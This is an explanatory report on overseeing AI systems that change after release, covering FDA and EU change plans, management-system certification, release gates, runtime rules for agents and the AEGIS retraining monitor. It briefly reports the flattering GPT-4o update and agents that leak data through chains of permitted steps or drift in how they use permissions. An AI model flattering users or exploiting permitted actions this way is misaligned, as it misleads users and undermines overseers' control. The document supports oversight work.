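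Both groups accept that the exception exists but disagree about what would make it equivalent. The two systems are alike in legal effect, because a change that the provider planned and the assessment covered needs no second assessment. But only the FDA has published a detailed template with examples. The Commission has not yet issued its required guidelines on substantial modification, so a provider can use the exception without knowing how precisely it must describe a change. The October 2025 complaint by Carvalho and colleagues still holds.

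The two systems also differ in who judges the plan. The FDA decides on every PCCP. Under the AI Act, providers of some high-risk systems, including hiring tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The maker of a hiring tool could therefore write the plan, assess it and later decide that an update complied with it. Such a plan would still fix the tests in advance, but it would lack the outside approval that the case for PCCPs largely depends on.

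Makers of medical AI must also apply device law's separate test for significant changes. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no PCCP procedure to exempt planned updates from this test. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the MDR. A manufacturer would submit its plan with the device application and could then make the listed changes without a new authorisation. The proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026, when Freyer and colleagues completed their analysis. They want official guidance on how to implement plans, and on what evidence and monitoring a change outside a plan would need.

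The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 took a different approach to reducing the overlap between the two laws, letting the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Khan and Saeed conclude in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that manufacturers will still have to coordinate the two laws. The EU does not yet have a settled procedure for using its legal exception for planned changes.

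### How many devices have a plan

Almarie and colleagues found a plan for future changes in the public summaries of only 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that the FDA authorised in 2024. Radiology had the most plans, but only 15 of its 125 devices (12%) had one, compared with 13 of 43 devices (30%) in all other specialties combined. US manufacturers included a plan for 17 of their 71 devices (24%), and foreign manufacturers for 11 of 97 (11%).

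Carvalho and colleagues give a much lower figure, with plans for 15 of the 1,016 AI devices authorised up to the end of 2024. The two counts can't both be right if they use the same definitions. Almarie and colleagues' count is the better guide because they extracted it by hand from the documents for each device, although they would have missed any plan that a summary left out.

The 2024 figure is also early, because the FDA only finalised its guidance on 4 December of that year. The manufacturers of nearly all these devices must have applied while the guidance was still a draft. A search in early December 2026 found no comparable count for 2025 or 2026.

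Only 49 of the same 168 summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the device detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears). Without the original figures, hospitals and other outsiders can't tell whether an updated version matches them.

### Fibresolve, an update made under a plan

IMVARIA's Fibresolve software analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that they must distinguish from more than 200 other diseases. When scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised version 1 with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports how the company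 tested version 2 under that plan.

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 keeps the old model and adds a vision transformer, which relates every region of the scan to every other. The new model also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the two models' results, but uses version 1 alone if any of the extra information is missing. The plan specified this change in advance. The change goes well beyond retraining on newer data, so a change envelope can be fairly wide.

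The company ran both versions on the 300 patients from version 1's main study, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases. Specialists had settled each diagnosis, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of the patients. None of these patients were in the training data. Version 2 had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1, which meant showing that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.

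| Patients | Measure | Version 1 (95% interval) | Version 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (31.0–51.7) | 44.6% (34.4–55.3) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (81.5–90.5) | 88.0% (83.0–91.7) |
| 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% (39.8–69.3) | 57.5% (42.2–71.5) |
| 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans | Specificity | 82.5% (73.7–88.8) | 84.5% (76.0–90.4) |

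The company intends the software for thin-slice scans. Because both versions scored the same patients, the differences between them are more informative than the separate intervals. Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (interval −0.5 to +3.7). Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10, but both also include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better.

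The percentages correspond to small numbers of people. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with IPF, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 patients without IPF, compared with 29. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

Another 29 patients had no record of forced vital capacity, so version 2 used the old model for them and necessarily produced the same result as version 1. Including these patients reflects how hospitals would use the software, but it also makes the two versions look slightly more alike.

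The 10-point margin is large for a test that detects 41% of cases. A new version that detected only 32% would be within the margin, although it would find about a fifth fewer patients. The company derived the margin from the lower end of version 1's confidence interval. With that method, a smaller original study would, oddly, have justified a looser margin, because its interval would have been wider. A better basis for the margin would be the number of missed diagnoses that doctors and patients could accept, particularly if the company means to use it for several updates.

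Reusing the original patients let the company compare the versions directly without paying for a new clinical study. But the cases date from 2005 to 2018 and come from two US centres, and 85.7% of the patients were White, so the test can't show how version 2 performs on newer scanners or in different populations. The test is also not an independent validation, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may gradually tune a model to cases they use repeatedly, so the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this bias.

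At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, and the full design and training procedure are proprietary. That is no reason to think the figures are wrong, and using a fixed set of patients and a margin chosen beforehand left the company less freedom than it would have had in most studies. But under the plan, the FDA did not have to examine the results before release, so the public evidence for the update comes largely from its seller. A hospital could add to this evidence by running both versions on 200 recent scans. At the study's rate of disagreement, the versions would differ on about seven patients, and specialists could review those cases in detail.

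### Changes that nobody imagined

A manufacturer can plan for a change without knowing every detail of it, by defining the test that the change must pass. The skin-lesion plan covers smartphones that didn't exist when the manufacturer wrote it, provided that their cameras meet the specification and the software performs well enough on them. A plan for retraining likewise covers data that nobody has collected yet. The usual objection to plans is correct in that they cover only the kinds of change someone has already thought of, and Freyer and colleagues argue that makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. But an unexpected change goes through the ordinary rules, so the manufacturer is no worse off than it would have been without a plan.

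Plans do not suit systems that keep learning without a defined limit, or that draw on outside databases whose contents change. They are also of little use when someone else makes the change, such as the supplier of the general-purpose model that a product runs on.

A more serious weakness is that a planned change can have effects that nobody predicted. For example, a plan that listed the formal evaluations OpenAI used in April 2025 would have allowed the flattering GPT-4o update. A plan may even increase this risk, because the manufacturer chooses the tests before building the new version, perhaps years before. At each update, someone should therefore ask whether the change could cause a harm that the agreed tests would miss. The manufacturer can also run additional tests, and its monitoring and rollback matter more because the agreed tests are older.

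How much freedom a plan gives depends on the regulator. Freyer and colleagues report that manufacturers with experience of PCCPs, for example in the US, find their flexibility limited to what the authority is willing to accept. They give no survey or count of how often this happens, and one of their affiliations is the device maker Philips. But the claim fits the FDA's guidance. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a short list of specific changes, and it may refuse a change for one device that it accepts for another. It also notes that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes, so a manufacturer that wants more flexibility can try proposing a more demanding protocol.

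## Certifying the organisation and naming who is responsible

A plan approved in advance suits changes that a manufacturer can list and test, but many AI products change too often for such a plan. A company that releases a new version every week produces 52 a year, too many for an outside reviewer to examine one by one. The company's release procedure changes much more slowly. It sets out who proposes an update, which tests the update must pass, who can refuse it and how staff withdraw it. A reviewer who inspects that procedure learns something about all 52 versions, if the company follows it.

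Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare how quickly different audit findings go out of date. Findings about a model age fastest, because models and the methods for defeating their safeguards keep changing. Findings about logging, access controls and monitoring last longer. Findings about who may approve, escalate or override a decision last longest and are the cheapest to obtain. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements. But findings about who may make decisions last partly because they don't depend on how the model behaves. For example, the finding that a company has a release committee stays true even after a bad release.

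Users need to know how many bad updates the procedure stops. Suppose a company updates its system weekly, one update in 20 has a serious fault, and the procedure catches 80% of those. The company would still release 52 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.52 faulty versions a year, or about one every two years. A reviewer who confirms only that the procedure exists can't tell whether it catches 80% of faulty updates or 20%.

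### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. Organisations that develop, supply or use AI can adopt it voluntarily. It sets several duties that concern change:

- The organisation must plan any changes to the management system itself, such as a new approval committee.
- It must control planned changes to its operations, review the consequences of unintended ones and act to limit any harm.
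- It must repeat its risk assessment, and its assessment of effects on people and society, at planned intervals or when significant changes arise.

The standard doesn't define "significant", so each organisation sets its own threshold, and a reviewer should ask to see it in writing. An annex lists 38 controls, or safeguards, one of which covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support once a system is running. An organisation can leave out a control if it records its reasons in a "statement of applicability", which is usually more informative for a buyer than the certificate.

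Internal auditors must be impartial and must check at planned intervals whether the organisation follows the standard and its own rules. Senior managers must then review the results, along with monitoring data and past failures, and decide what to change. Auditors usually work from samples, so they can miss many problems. If a vendor skipped a required test for 5 of its 52 releases, an auditor who examined ten releases at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all five.

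ISO writes the standard, but outside certification bodies issue the certificates. They first examine an organisation's documents, then visit to check whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. A company with weekly releases may ship about 50 versions between audits.

The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope, which may be one division or one office. It gives no error rate for any product, and the rules for certification bodies forbid a company to display the certification mark on a product as if the product itself had been certified. A hospital choosing between two sepsis alarms can't tell from their makers' certificates which alarm misses fewer patients. Leading AI developers also publish security certificates. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence, as of December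 2025, that outside assurance went beyond such narrow technical matters to cover how these companies are governed.

### Three other sets of rules for managing change

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its playbook lists suggested actions for each. Those under Manage 4, which covers systems already in use, are more concrete than the wording of ISO/IEC 42001. They include keeping a database of every system change, with the reason for it and how staff made, tested and released it. Other suggested actions are to keep version histories and a log of errors and near-misses, run adversarial tests on a schedule, and retire systems whose risks exceed the organisation's stated tolerance. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and will update the playbook afterwards, so a company that copies these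 actions into a template should note which version it used.

Article 17 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It must include written procedures for managing modifications, for testing before, during and after development, and for monitoring after sale. It must also set out what managers and other staff are responsible for, in an accountability framework. The conformity assessment covers this quality system. When an outside body carries out the assessment under the Act's own procedure, it examines the quality system and the product's technical documentation, then audits the quality system periodically. For a hiring tool, the maker checks the quality system and the documentation itself.

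Vehicle regulators have gone furthest in certifying how a company makes updates. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires a car maker to obtain a certificate for its software update management system before it can get a vehicle type approved under the regulation. The certificate is valid for up to three years. For each update, the maker must be able to identify the affected vehicles, check that the new software is compatible with them, and record whether the update affects an approved system or vehicle safety. If an update affects the approval, the maker must go back to the approval authority.

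The regulation also requires a vehicle to return to its earlier software, or enter a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car brake too late.

| Rules | Legal force | What the organisation must show about a change | What still needs a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; outside bodies can certify | It controls planned changes and reassesses risk after significant ones | How well any particular system works |
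| NIST Manage 4 | Voluntary; no certificate | It records why and how it made, tested and released each change | Whether the tests were good enough |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Binding on high-risk providers from December 2027 or August 2028 | It has written procedures for modifications and responsibilities for staff | The system's compliance with the high-risk requirements |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | A condition of vehicle approval where countries apply it | It identifies the vehicles, approvals and safety functions that an update affects | Any change to an approved function |

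Both binding regimes keep a product check alongside the process check. The vehicle rule is the better model for reviewers of adaptive systems, because the certified process includes a test to decide which changes go back to the regulator. The rule works partly because vehicle approvals refer to defined functions, such as braking and steering, but retraining a general-purpose model can alter thousands of behaviours that nobody has listed.

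### Who owns a change and who can stop it

Procedures need people with the power to enforce them. Large companies often divide the work into "three lines", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, revised in 2020:

- **Owners** build and run the system, and answer for its risks.
- **Risk control** staff set standards, provide expertise and challenge the owners' decisions.
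- **Internal audit** examines the work of both and reports to the board.

The bank in the earlier credit-limit example follows this pattern. The division matters most when an update is late or commercially important. For example, the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update could only advise.

For every system, a company should name who can block a release, who can order a rollback and who can switch the system off. Owners are usually quickest to roll back, so they need that power, but risk control should be able to order a rollback over their objections. Internal audit should neither roll back a system nor order a rollback, because it would later have to audit its own decision. A sensible rule lets one person stop a system but requires two or more to restart it.

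Turning a system off can also cause harm. A hospital that turns off a faulty sepsis alarm at night may miss patients the alarm would have caught. NIST suggests that organisations set thresholds in advance for bypassing or deactivating a system, keep backup systems ready, preserve the evidence and agree on criteria for bringing the repaired system back. If another company controls the model, the deployer's only option may be to stop using it.

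The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice divides responsibility in a similar way for companies whose models pose "systemic risks", such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets this part of the Code. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it. The measure names four responsibilities and gives conditions for each. The table takes these from the Code and adds a question a reviewer could ask.

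| Responsibility | Who holds it under Measure 8.1 | A question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, or an independent council or board | What did it decide after the last serious incident? |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with duties passed down to managers | Who, by name, owns the risk of this update? |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Can this person delay a release? |
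| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, supported by internal audit and, as appropriate, outside assurance | Does the auditor test whether controls work, or only whether staff completed the forms? |

Smaller companies can meet simpler conditions, such as having one board member hold the oversight role. Under Measure 8.2, people with these responsibilities also need suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team needs computing power to rerun an evaluation when it doubts the owners' results. Measure 8.3 covers culture, and its suggested indicators include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and evidence that managers act on reports.

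These responsibilities continue when the company releases a new version. The Code's glossary, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, generally defines "model" as all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including versions with different tools or safeguards. Signatories must also record the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies.

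A company describes who is responsible for what in a Safety and Security Framework. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, has released an example into the public domain, with sample wording and blank sections for companies to adapt. Published frameworks can lack detail on this subject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's framework zero for a central risk function and zero for people designated to challenge management, because the framework mentioned neither. It gave half marks for internal audit because the framework was subject to audit but did not make clear whether auditors would examine how well the controls worked. The scores measure what a framework discloses, so Microsoft may have had such people without mentioning them.

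According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a company can rely on the Code to help demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August.

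A deeper objection to reviewing procedures is that the company may have written the standard it meets. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public classification of these choices, which companies would have to disclose but would remain free to make. The Code's duty to track key decisions partly achieves this, but only the AI Office can demand the records. A review template can go further by requiring the reason for each pass mark and the name of the person who set it.

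### The stages of an internal audit

Much current practice resembles a method from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, several of them at Google. They borrowed from auditing in aerospace, medical devices and finance, and called the method SMACTR after its stages:

1. **Scoping.** Auditors examine the intended use and the harm it could do, and decide which principles the system must satisfy.
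2. **Mapping.** They identify who built the system and whom it affects, interview staff, and begin a list of possible failures ranked by risk.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the development records, including a design checklist, descriptions of the data and model cards. Missing records are themselves a finding.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, concentrating on the risks they ranked highest.
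5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the original principles, agree on remedies with the developers, and write a report and a design history.

Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR mainly for audits before launch. A company can't repeat all of it every week, but it could go back to the stage that a change affects. A retrained hiring model needs new testing and new data records. If the employer starts to use the model for promotions, auditors should return to scoping, because both the purpose and the people affected have changed. They can use the design history to see which earlier conclusions they can still use.

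### A governance charter, clause by clause

A charter puts these powers and duties into one document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) contains a twelve-clause template for organisations that run AI agents. Adopters fill in or change the values in italics, and the right-hand column adds a way to check each clause.

| Clause | What the organisation commits to | How a reviewer could check it |
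|---|---|---|
| 1. Mandate | A governance function can approve, restrict or refuse any deployment and halt any system | Ask when it last refused or halted one |
| 2. Council | A council with *one external member* meets *monthly* and records its reasons and the alternatives | Read the records of several decisions |
| 3. Officer | An AI governance officer reports to *the chief executive* and owns the policies in clauses 5 to 9 | See whether the officer also has sales or release targets |
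| 4. Risk appetite | The council sets how much autonomy each type of task allows, which actions need human review and what stops an agent automatically | Trigger a stop in a test |
| 5. Authority | Each agent has declared rights to data, inferences, tools and actions, and can't pass on a right it lacks | Compare the register with the agents' actual permissions |
| 6. Enforcement | A checkpoint allows, denies or sends for review every retrieval, tool call and action, and logs the result | Look for actions with no logged decision |
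| 7. Records | Staff can reconstruct any sampled action within *one hour* | Choose an action and time them |
| 8. Evaluation | No release goes ahead without the required tests, including tests on relevant groups | Match releases to test results |
| 9. Memory and feedback | Each memory store has rules on scope, retention, inspection and deletion, and retraining on feedback has a recorded basis | Delete a test entry and try to retrieve it |
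| 10. Legal basis | The organisation records why it may process the data and which laws cover each system | Check a system that recently gained a data source |
| 11. Measurement | The council receives performance measures *quarterly* | Check that the figures led to decisions |
| 12. Review | The council reviews the charter *annually* and when the law changes, and logs every policy revision | Compare the current policies with the log |

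The one-hour deadline in clause 7 is useful because anyone can test it. To reconstruct an action, staff have to trace it from the source data through the model's output and the decision to its effect. For an agent that sent an unexpected email, they would need the prompt, memory and tool list as they stood at that step. An organisation will fail the test if it stores these only for the latest version, or if it has to reconstruct events from staff emails. The deadline is for finding out what happened, and an agent can do a great deal of damage in an hour, so the automatic stops in clause 4 have to come first.

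Unusually, Clause 11 requires someone to escalate the matter if the checkpoints never refuse anything, because this may mean that the checks aren't working.

The charter leaves some gaps for an adopter to fill. A council that meets monthly can't handle a failure at three in the morning, and clause 1 doesn't name anyone on duty who can. A companion risk form does record who holds the kill switch, which actions staff can reverse and who answers for an action outside an agent's authority. Staff complete the form before deployment and after every change in an agent's authority. But they don't have to complete a new one if a supplier replaces the underlying model and the permissions stay the same. An adopter should also require a new form after any change to the model, prompt or memory policy.

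### The FDA's attempt to assess firms

The FDA's Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, began in 2017 and tested whether a regulator could rely more on assessing the company and less on reviewing each product. Developers that demonstrated "organizational excellence" would get faster reviews, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence medical devices* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Nine companies took part, including Apple, Roche, Samsung and Verily.

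The FDA proposed to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. It would then decide how much review each product needed based on its risk, still carry out a shortened review of riskier software, and monitor products in use.

In its final report, in September 2022, the FDA concluded that it could not implement the approach under its existing legal powers and that a new system would need legislation. Those powers had also limited the pilot to products that followed the De Novo route for new types of device, and few were available. Three months later, Congress passed a law that instead authorised change control plans for particular devices.

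Defenders of management systems can fairly reply that Pre-Cert ran into legal limits, and that the FDA did not find good companies making unsafe software. They can also point to the vehicle rule, under which regulators certify a process but still examine important changes. Gomez and colleagues argue similarly for combining audits of models, technical controls and governance, though they rate the combination as the most expensive option.

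The reply defends the idea but doesn't supply the missing evidence. After five years with volunteers, the pilot had not shown that companies with better appraisals make safer updates. Companies also sometimes change before their certificates expire. Pear Therapeutics, one of the nine participants, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the final report.

A more direct test would be for an auditor to put deliberately damaged versions into a company's release process, without telling the reviewers which ones, and count how many they stop. If the reviewers stopped all 20 versions in a random sample, the auditor could be 95% confident that the process catches at least 86% of faults of that kind. The auditor would learn little about other kinds of fault, and could test whether the company would catch a chatbot that flatters users only by thinking to plant one.

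## Checking the system continuously while it runs

An organisation can hold every certificate and still not know whether its sepsis alarm works as well this month as last unless someone measures it. In continuous review, the reviewer states the conditions and results on which an approval rests, and the approval lapses when measurements show that they no longer hold. Suppose a hospital accepted the alarm because it caught at least 75% of sepsis cases among adults in intensive care. If that figure falls to 68%, or doctors start using the alarm on a children's ward, the hospital no longer has its original reason for relying on it, even if the software has not changed.

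A yearly review would also find the decline, but later. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a month and the alarm's detection rate falls from 80% to 70% just after a review, the alarm will miss 24 more cases before the next review.

The deployer usually has to do some of this work, because it holds the records of what happened to patients. NHS guidance makes hospitals responsible for assessing the effect of a developer's updates, and the DCB0160 standard makes such monitoring a legal duty in England and Wales. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, recommends checks for hospital departments but doesn't cover the vendors' own surveillance, which falls under other rules.

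Monitoring everything is expensive. In the think-tank paper *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) agrees that testing before sale is not enough when problems take time to appear, but would inspect only devices with objective concerns about the consistency of their output. That would cost less, but someone must already be measuring the output to raise the concern.

### Gates that block a release

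An automated release gate is software that compares a proposed version with preset limits and blocks it if it doesn't meet them. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that scores four things from 0 to 100: how the agent behaves in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, the evidence that it complies with the relevant rules, and the organisation's control over it, including approval, monitoring and rollback.

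The gate combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a single low score lowers the result more than it would with an ordinary average. An agent with scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20 has an ordinary average of 76 but a geometric mean of 64. Even 64 might pass a low threshold, so some faults block a release whatever the combined score. These "hard blocks" include a critical safety failure, misuse of a tool and missing compliance evidence. If a whole category lacks evidence, the gate blocks the release until someone supplies it.

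The gate's treatment of missing evidence is the feature most worth copying, because a busy team can easily mistake an empty field for a pass. Bousetouane reports that the scores separated riskier from safer configurations on unseen tests in healthcare and finance. But Bousetouane works for the company behind the gate, and that company's software ran the tests. A gate runs only when someone proposes a release, so a team that wants to catch drift has to rerun it on a schedule.

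### Documents that people revise as evidence arrives

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues, proposes a running record for learning systems. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some results over others. A Reward Report sets out what the system is optimising for, why the designers chose that goal, whom it affects and how it might go wrong. A maintenance section gives the revision schedule, the events that require an earlier revision and a log of changes.

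The report separates the measures that the system is trained to improve from "oversight" measures, which people monitor but don't use in training. For the GPT-4o update, users' thumbs-up ratings would have been a training measure and flattery an oversight measure. Nothing in the document stops a system when its report goes out of date, so a review template should give each report an expiry date.

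A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can also be checked while the system runs. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars, in which developers attach a measurable indicator to each claim in the argument. When an indicator crosses its limit, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether the argument still holds.

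A safety case for the sepsis alarm might depend on the claims that the alarm catches 75% of cases and that nurses respond within 15 minutes. If a staff shortage lengthens the response to 40 minutes, the second claim becomes false even though the model is just as accurate. A test of the model alone would miss this. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their method on a template about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so we don't yet know how well it works for a product in daily use.

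### Rules on an agent's sequence of actions

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable on their own. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a company database and then emails someone outside the company. The agent may have permission to do both, but doing one after the other could leak customer data. Ordinary access control checks each permission without considering what the agent has already done. Telling the agent in its prompt not to send such emails makes a leak less likely but can't rule it out.

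Their alternative is a rule that software outside the agent applies before every step. The rule takes four inputs: which agent is acting, everything it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and the state of the organisation, such as what other agents have accessed. It uses these to calculate the probability that the step would break a policy. The software can then allow the step, block it or ask a person. For instance, an agent could email outsiders freely until it opened a customer record, after which every external email would need approval.

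Such rules suit systems that change, because they apply to actions regardless of which model produced them. The rule about customer records still applies if a supplier replaces the model. Stored memory can weaken the rule, because an agent might save a customer's details in one session and email them in another. The history checked against the rule must therefore include where remembered information came from.

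Human approval is a limited safeguard here. A large group of agents can produce more requests than people can properly read, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with too much text and too little time may approve by reflex. They suggest using the rules to decide which requests need a person and what that person should see. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, add checks for patterns that build up through repetition. One transfer of $4,800 looks normal, but five to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. Their system also compares an agent's recent behaviour with its past behaviour, to catch an agent that stays within its permissions but starts to use them differently. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which performance began to decline after a median of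 73 interactions, which a busy agent could reach in a day. They have not yet tested their own system empirically.

### AEGIS and its four decisions

The most detailed published example of continuous review is for medical models that developers retrain repeatedly. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks, each time new data arrive, whether the newly retrained model is good enough to release and whether the model already in use is still safe. The paper tests the software on sepsis prediction and on outlining brain tumours in scans. Both tests were simulations with existing data, and the models were not meant for use with patients.

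In the sepsis trial, the software tested each new model on data from the same 4,067 patients, which it never used for training. It also compared 34 features of the incoming patients, such as vital signs, with earlier data. Its drift score is the share of those features with a statistically significant change in distribution, so a score of 0.412 means 14 of the 34 had changed.

The software checks the conditions below in order and stops at the first one that applies.

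| Order | Decision on the new model | Condition in the sepsis trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65, or another safety measure is below its floor |
| 2 | Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model (0.723) |
| 3 | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | The drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
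| 4 | Approve | None of the above |

The floor of 0.65 is roughly the sensitivity of the ordinary early-warning scores that hospitals already use. A model with lower sensitivity would catch fewer cases than the scores it was meant to improve on. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their thresholds as illustrative and tell manufacturers to derive their own from a formal risk analysis.

A separate alarm goes off if the last fully approved model's sensitivity on the new patients is below 0.65, if that sensitivity has dropped by a set amount (0.02 to 0.03) from the model's score on the fixed test set, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. The alarm is independent of the approval decision, so the software can approve a new model and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time. The worst combination is an alarm and a rejection of the new model, because the current model is then at risk and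 has no approved replacement. A hospital needs a fallback for that case, such as the ordinary early-warning scores.

The team ran 11 rounds, numbered 0 to 10. The first six used ordinary data from one hospital, and the software approved all of those models. The team designed the later rounds to produce particular decisions.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
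| 0 | Starting model | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Half the patients came from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary patients from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted measurements | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 ordinary patients from the first hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
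| 10 | 25,000 patients with false labels and added noise | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

### Why round 8 passed

The model in round 7 went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the reference, more than the permitted 0.015. The model in round 8 was 0.026 below, yet the software approved it. Under the rule printed in the Methods, that model should also have gone to clinical review.

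The article attributes the difference to a "gold-standard deferral" connected with the alarm. It reports that a simpler version of the software, with the same reference check but no alarm, would have sent round 8 to clinical review. The main text does not define the deferral or specify when it applies. An alarm about the old model seems to be able to suspend the reference check on the new one.

Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk to the current model strengthens the case for releasing an acceptable new one. That could be right if the new model handles the changed conditions better, but the article gives no evidence that it did. The last fully approved model, from round 5, had a sensitivity of 0.753. If the test set has the same share of sepsis cases as the first training set (8.8%), it contains about 360 cases, and the round 8 model would miss about 20 more of them than the round 5 model.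 A faulty data feed might also produce distorted measurements like these, so a hospital should check the feed before it changes the model.

The result of round 7 also depended on a few patients, because the drop exceeded the tolerance by only about two. When the team redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, only 59% of the draws led to clinical review. For smaller samples, Afdideh and colleagues recommend a non-inferiority test with a confidence interval, like the one IMVARIA used for Fibresolve.

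The other rounds reveal further gaps in the rules:

- Conditional approval applies only up to a drift score of 0.70. A change in 14 features put the new model under closer monitoring in round 6, but a change in all 34 did not in round 8.
- The reference check covers sensitivity alone. The software approved the round 9 model although false alarms had risen from 67 to 144 per 1,000 patients without sepsis.
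- The software added every batch to the training data whatever it decided about the model. After it rejected the round 10 model, more than half of its 48,994 training records came from the corrupted batch. The general design calls for expert review of new data first, and a real system would need it.

A reviewer can find such problems by recalculating past decisions from the written rule. If the results differ from the software's decisions, either the rule or the software needs correcting before anyone relies on the gate.

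### Detecting a real change of hospital

The engineered rounds show whether the software follows its decision logic. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the rounds are poor evidence that it would notice an unplanned change, so they ran a separate test. They set the thresholds using only the first hospital's data, then drew 100 batches of patients from each of the two hospitals at each of six batch sizes.

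| Patients per batch | Chance that a second-hospital batch scores higher (ROC-AUC) | Second-hospital batches flagged at 0.30 | First-hospital batches flagged | Average drift score, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 0.083 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0.153 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0% | 0.266 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0.396 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0.538 |

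With 100 patients, the drift score separated the two hospitals perfectly, but it never reached the threshold of 0.30, so the software would have flagged nothing. The score rises with batch size because a larger sample makes a small difference statistically significant. The same threshold is therefore too high for 100 patients and could be too low for 50,000, when trivial differences would exceed it. A hospital should set a threshold for the batch size it will use. Otherwise, an intensive care unit with 20 admissions a week would wait 25 weeks to collect the 500 patients this threshold needs.

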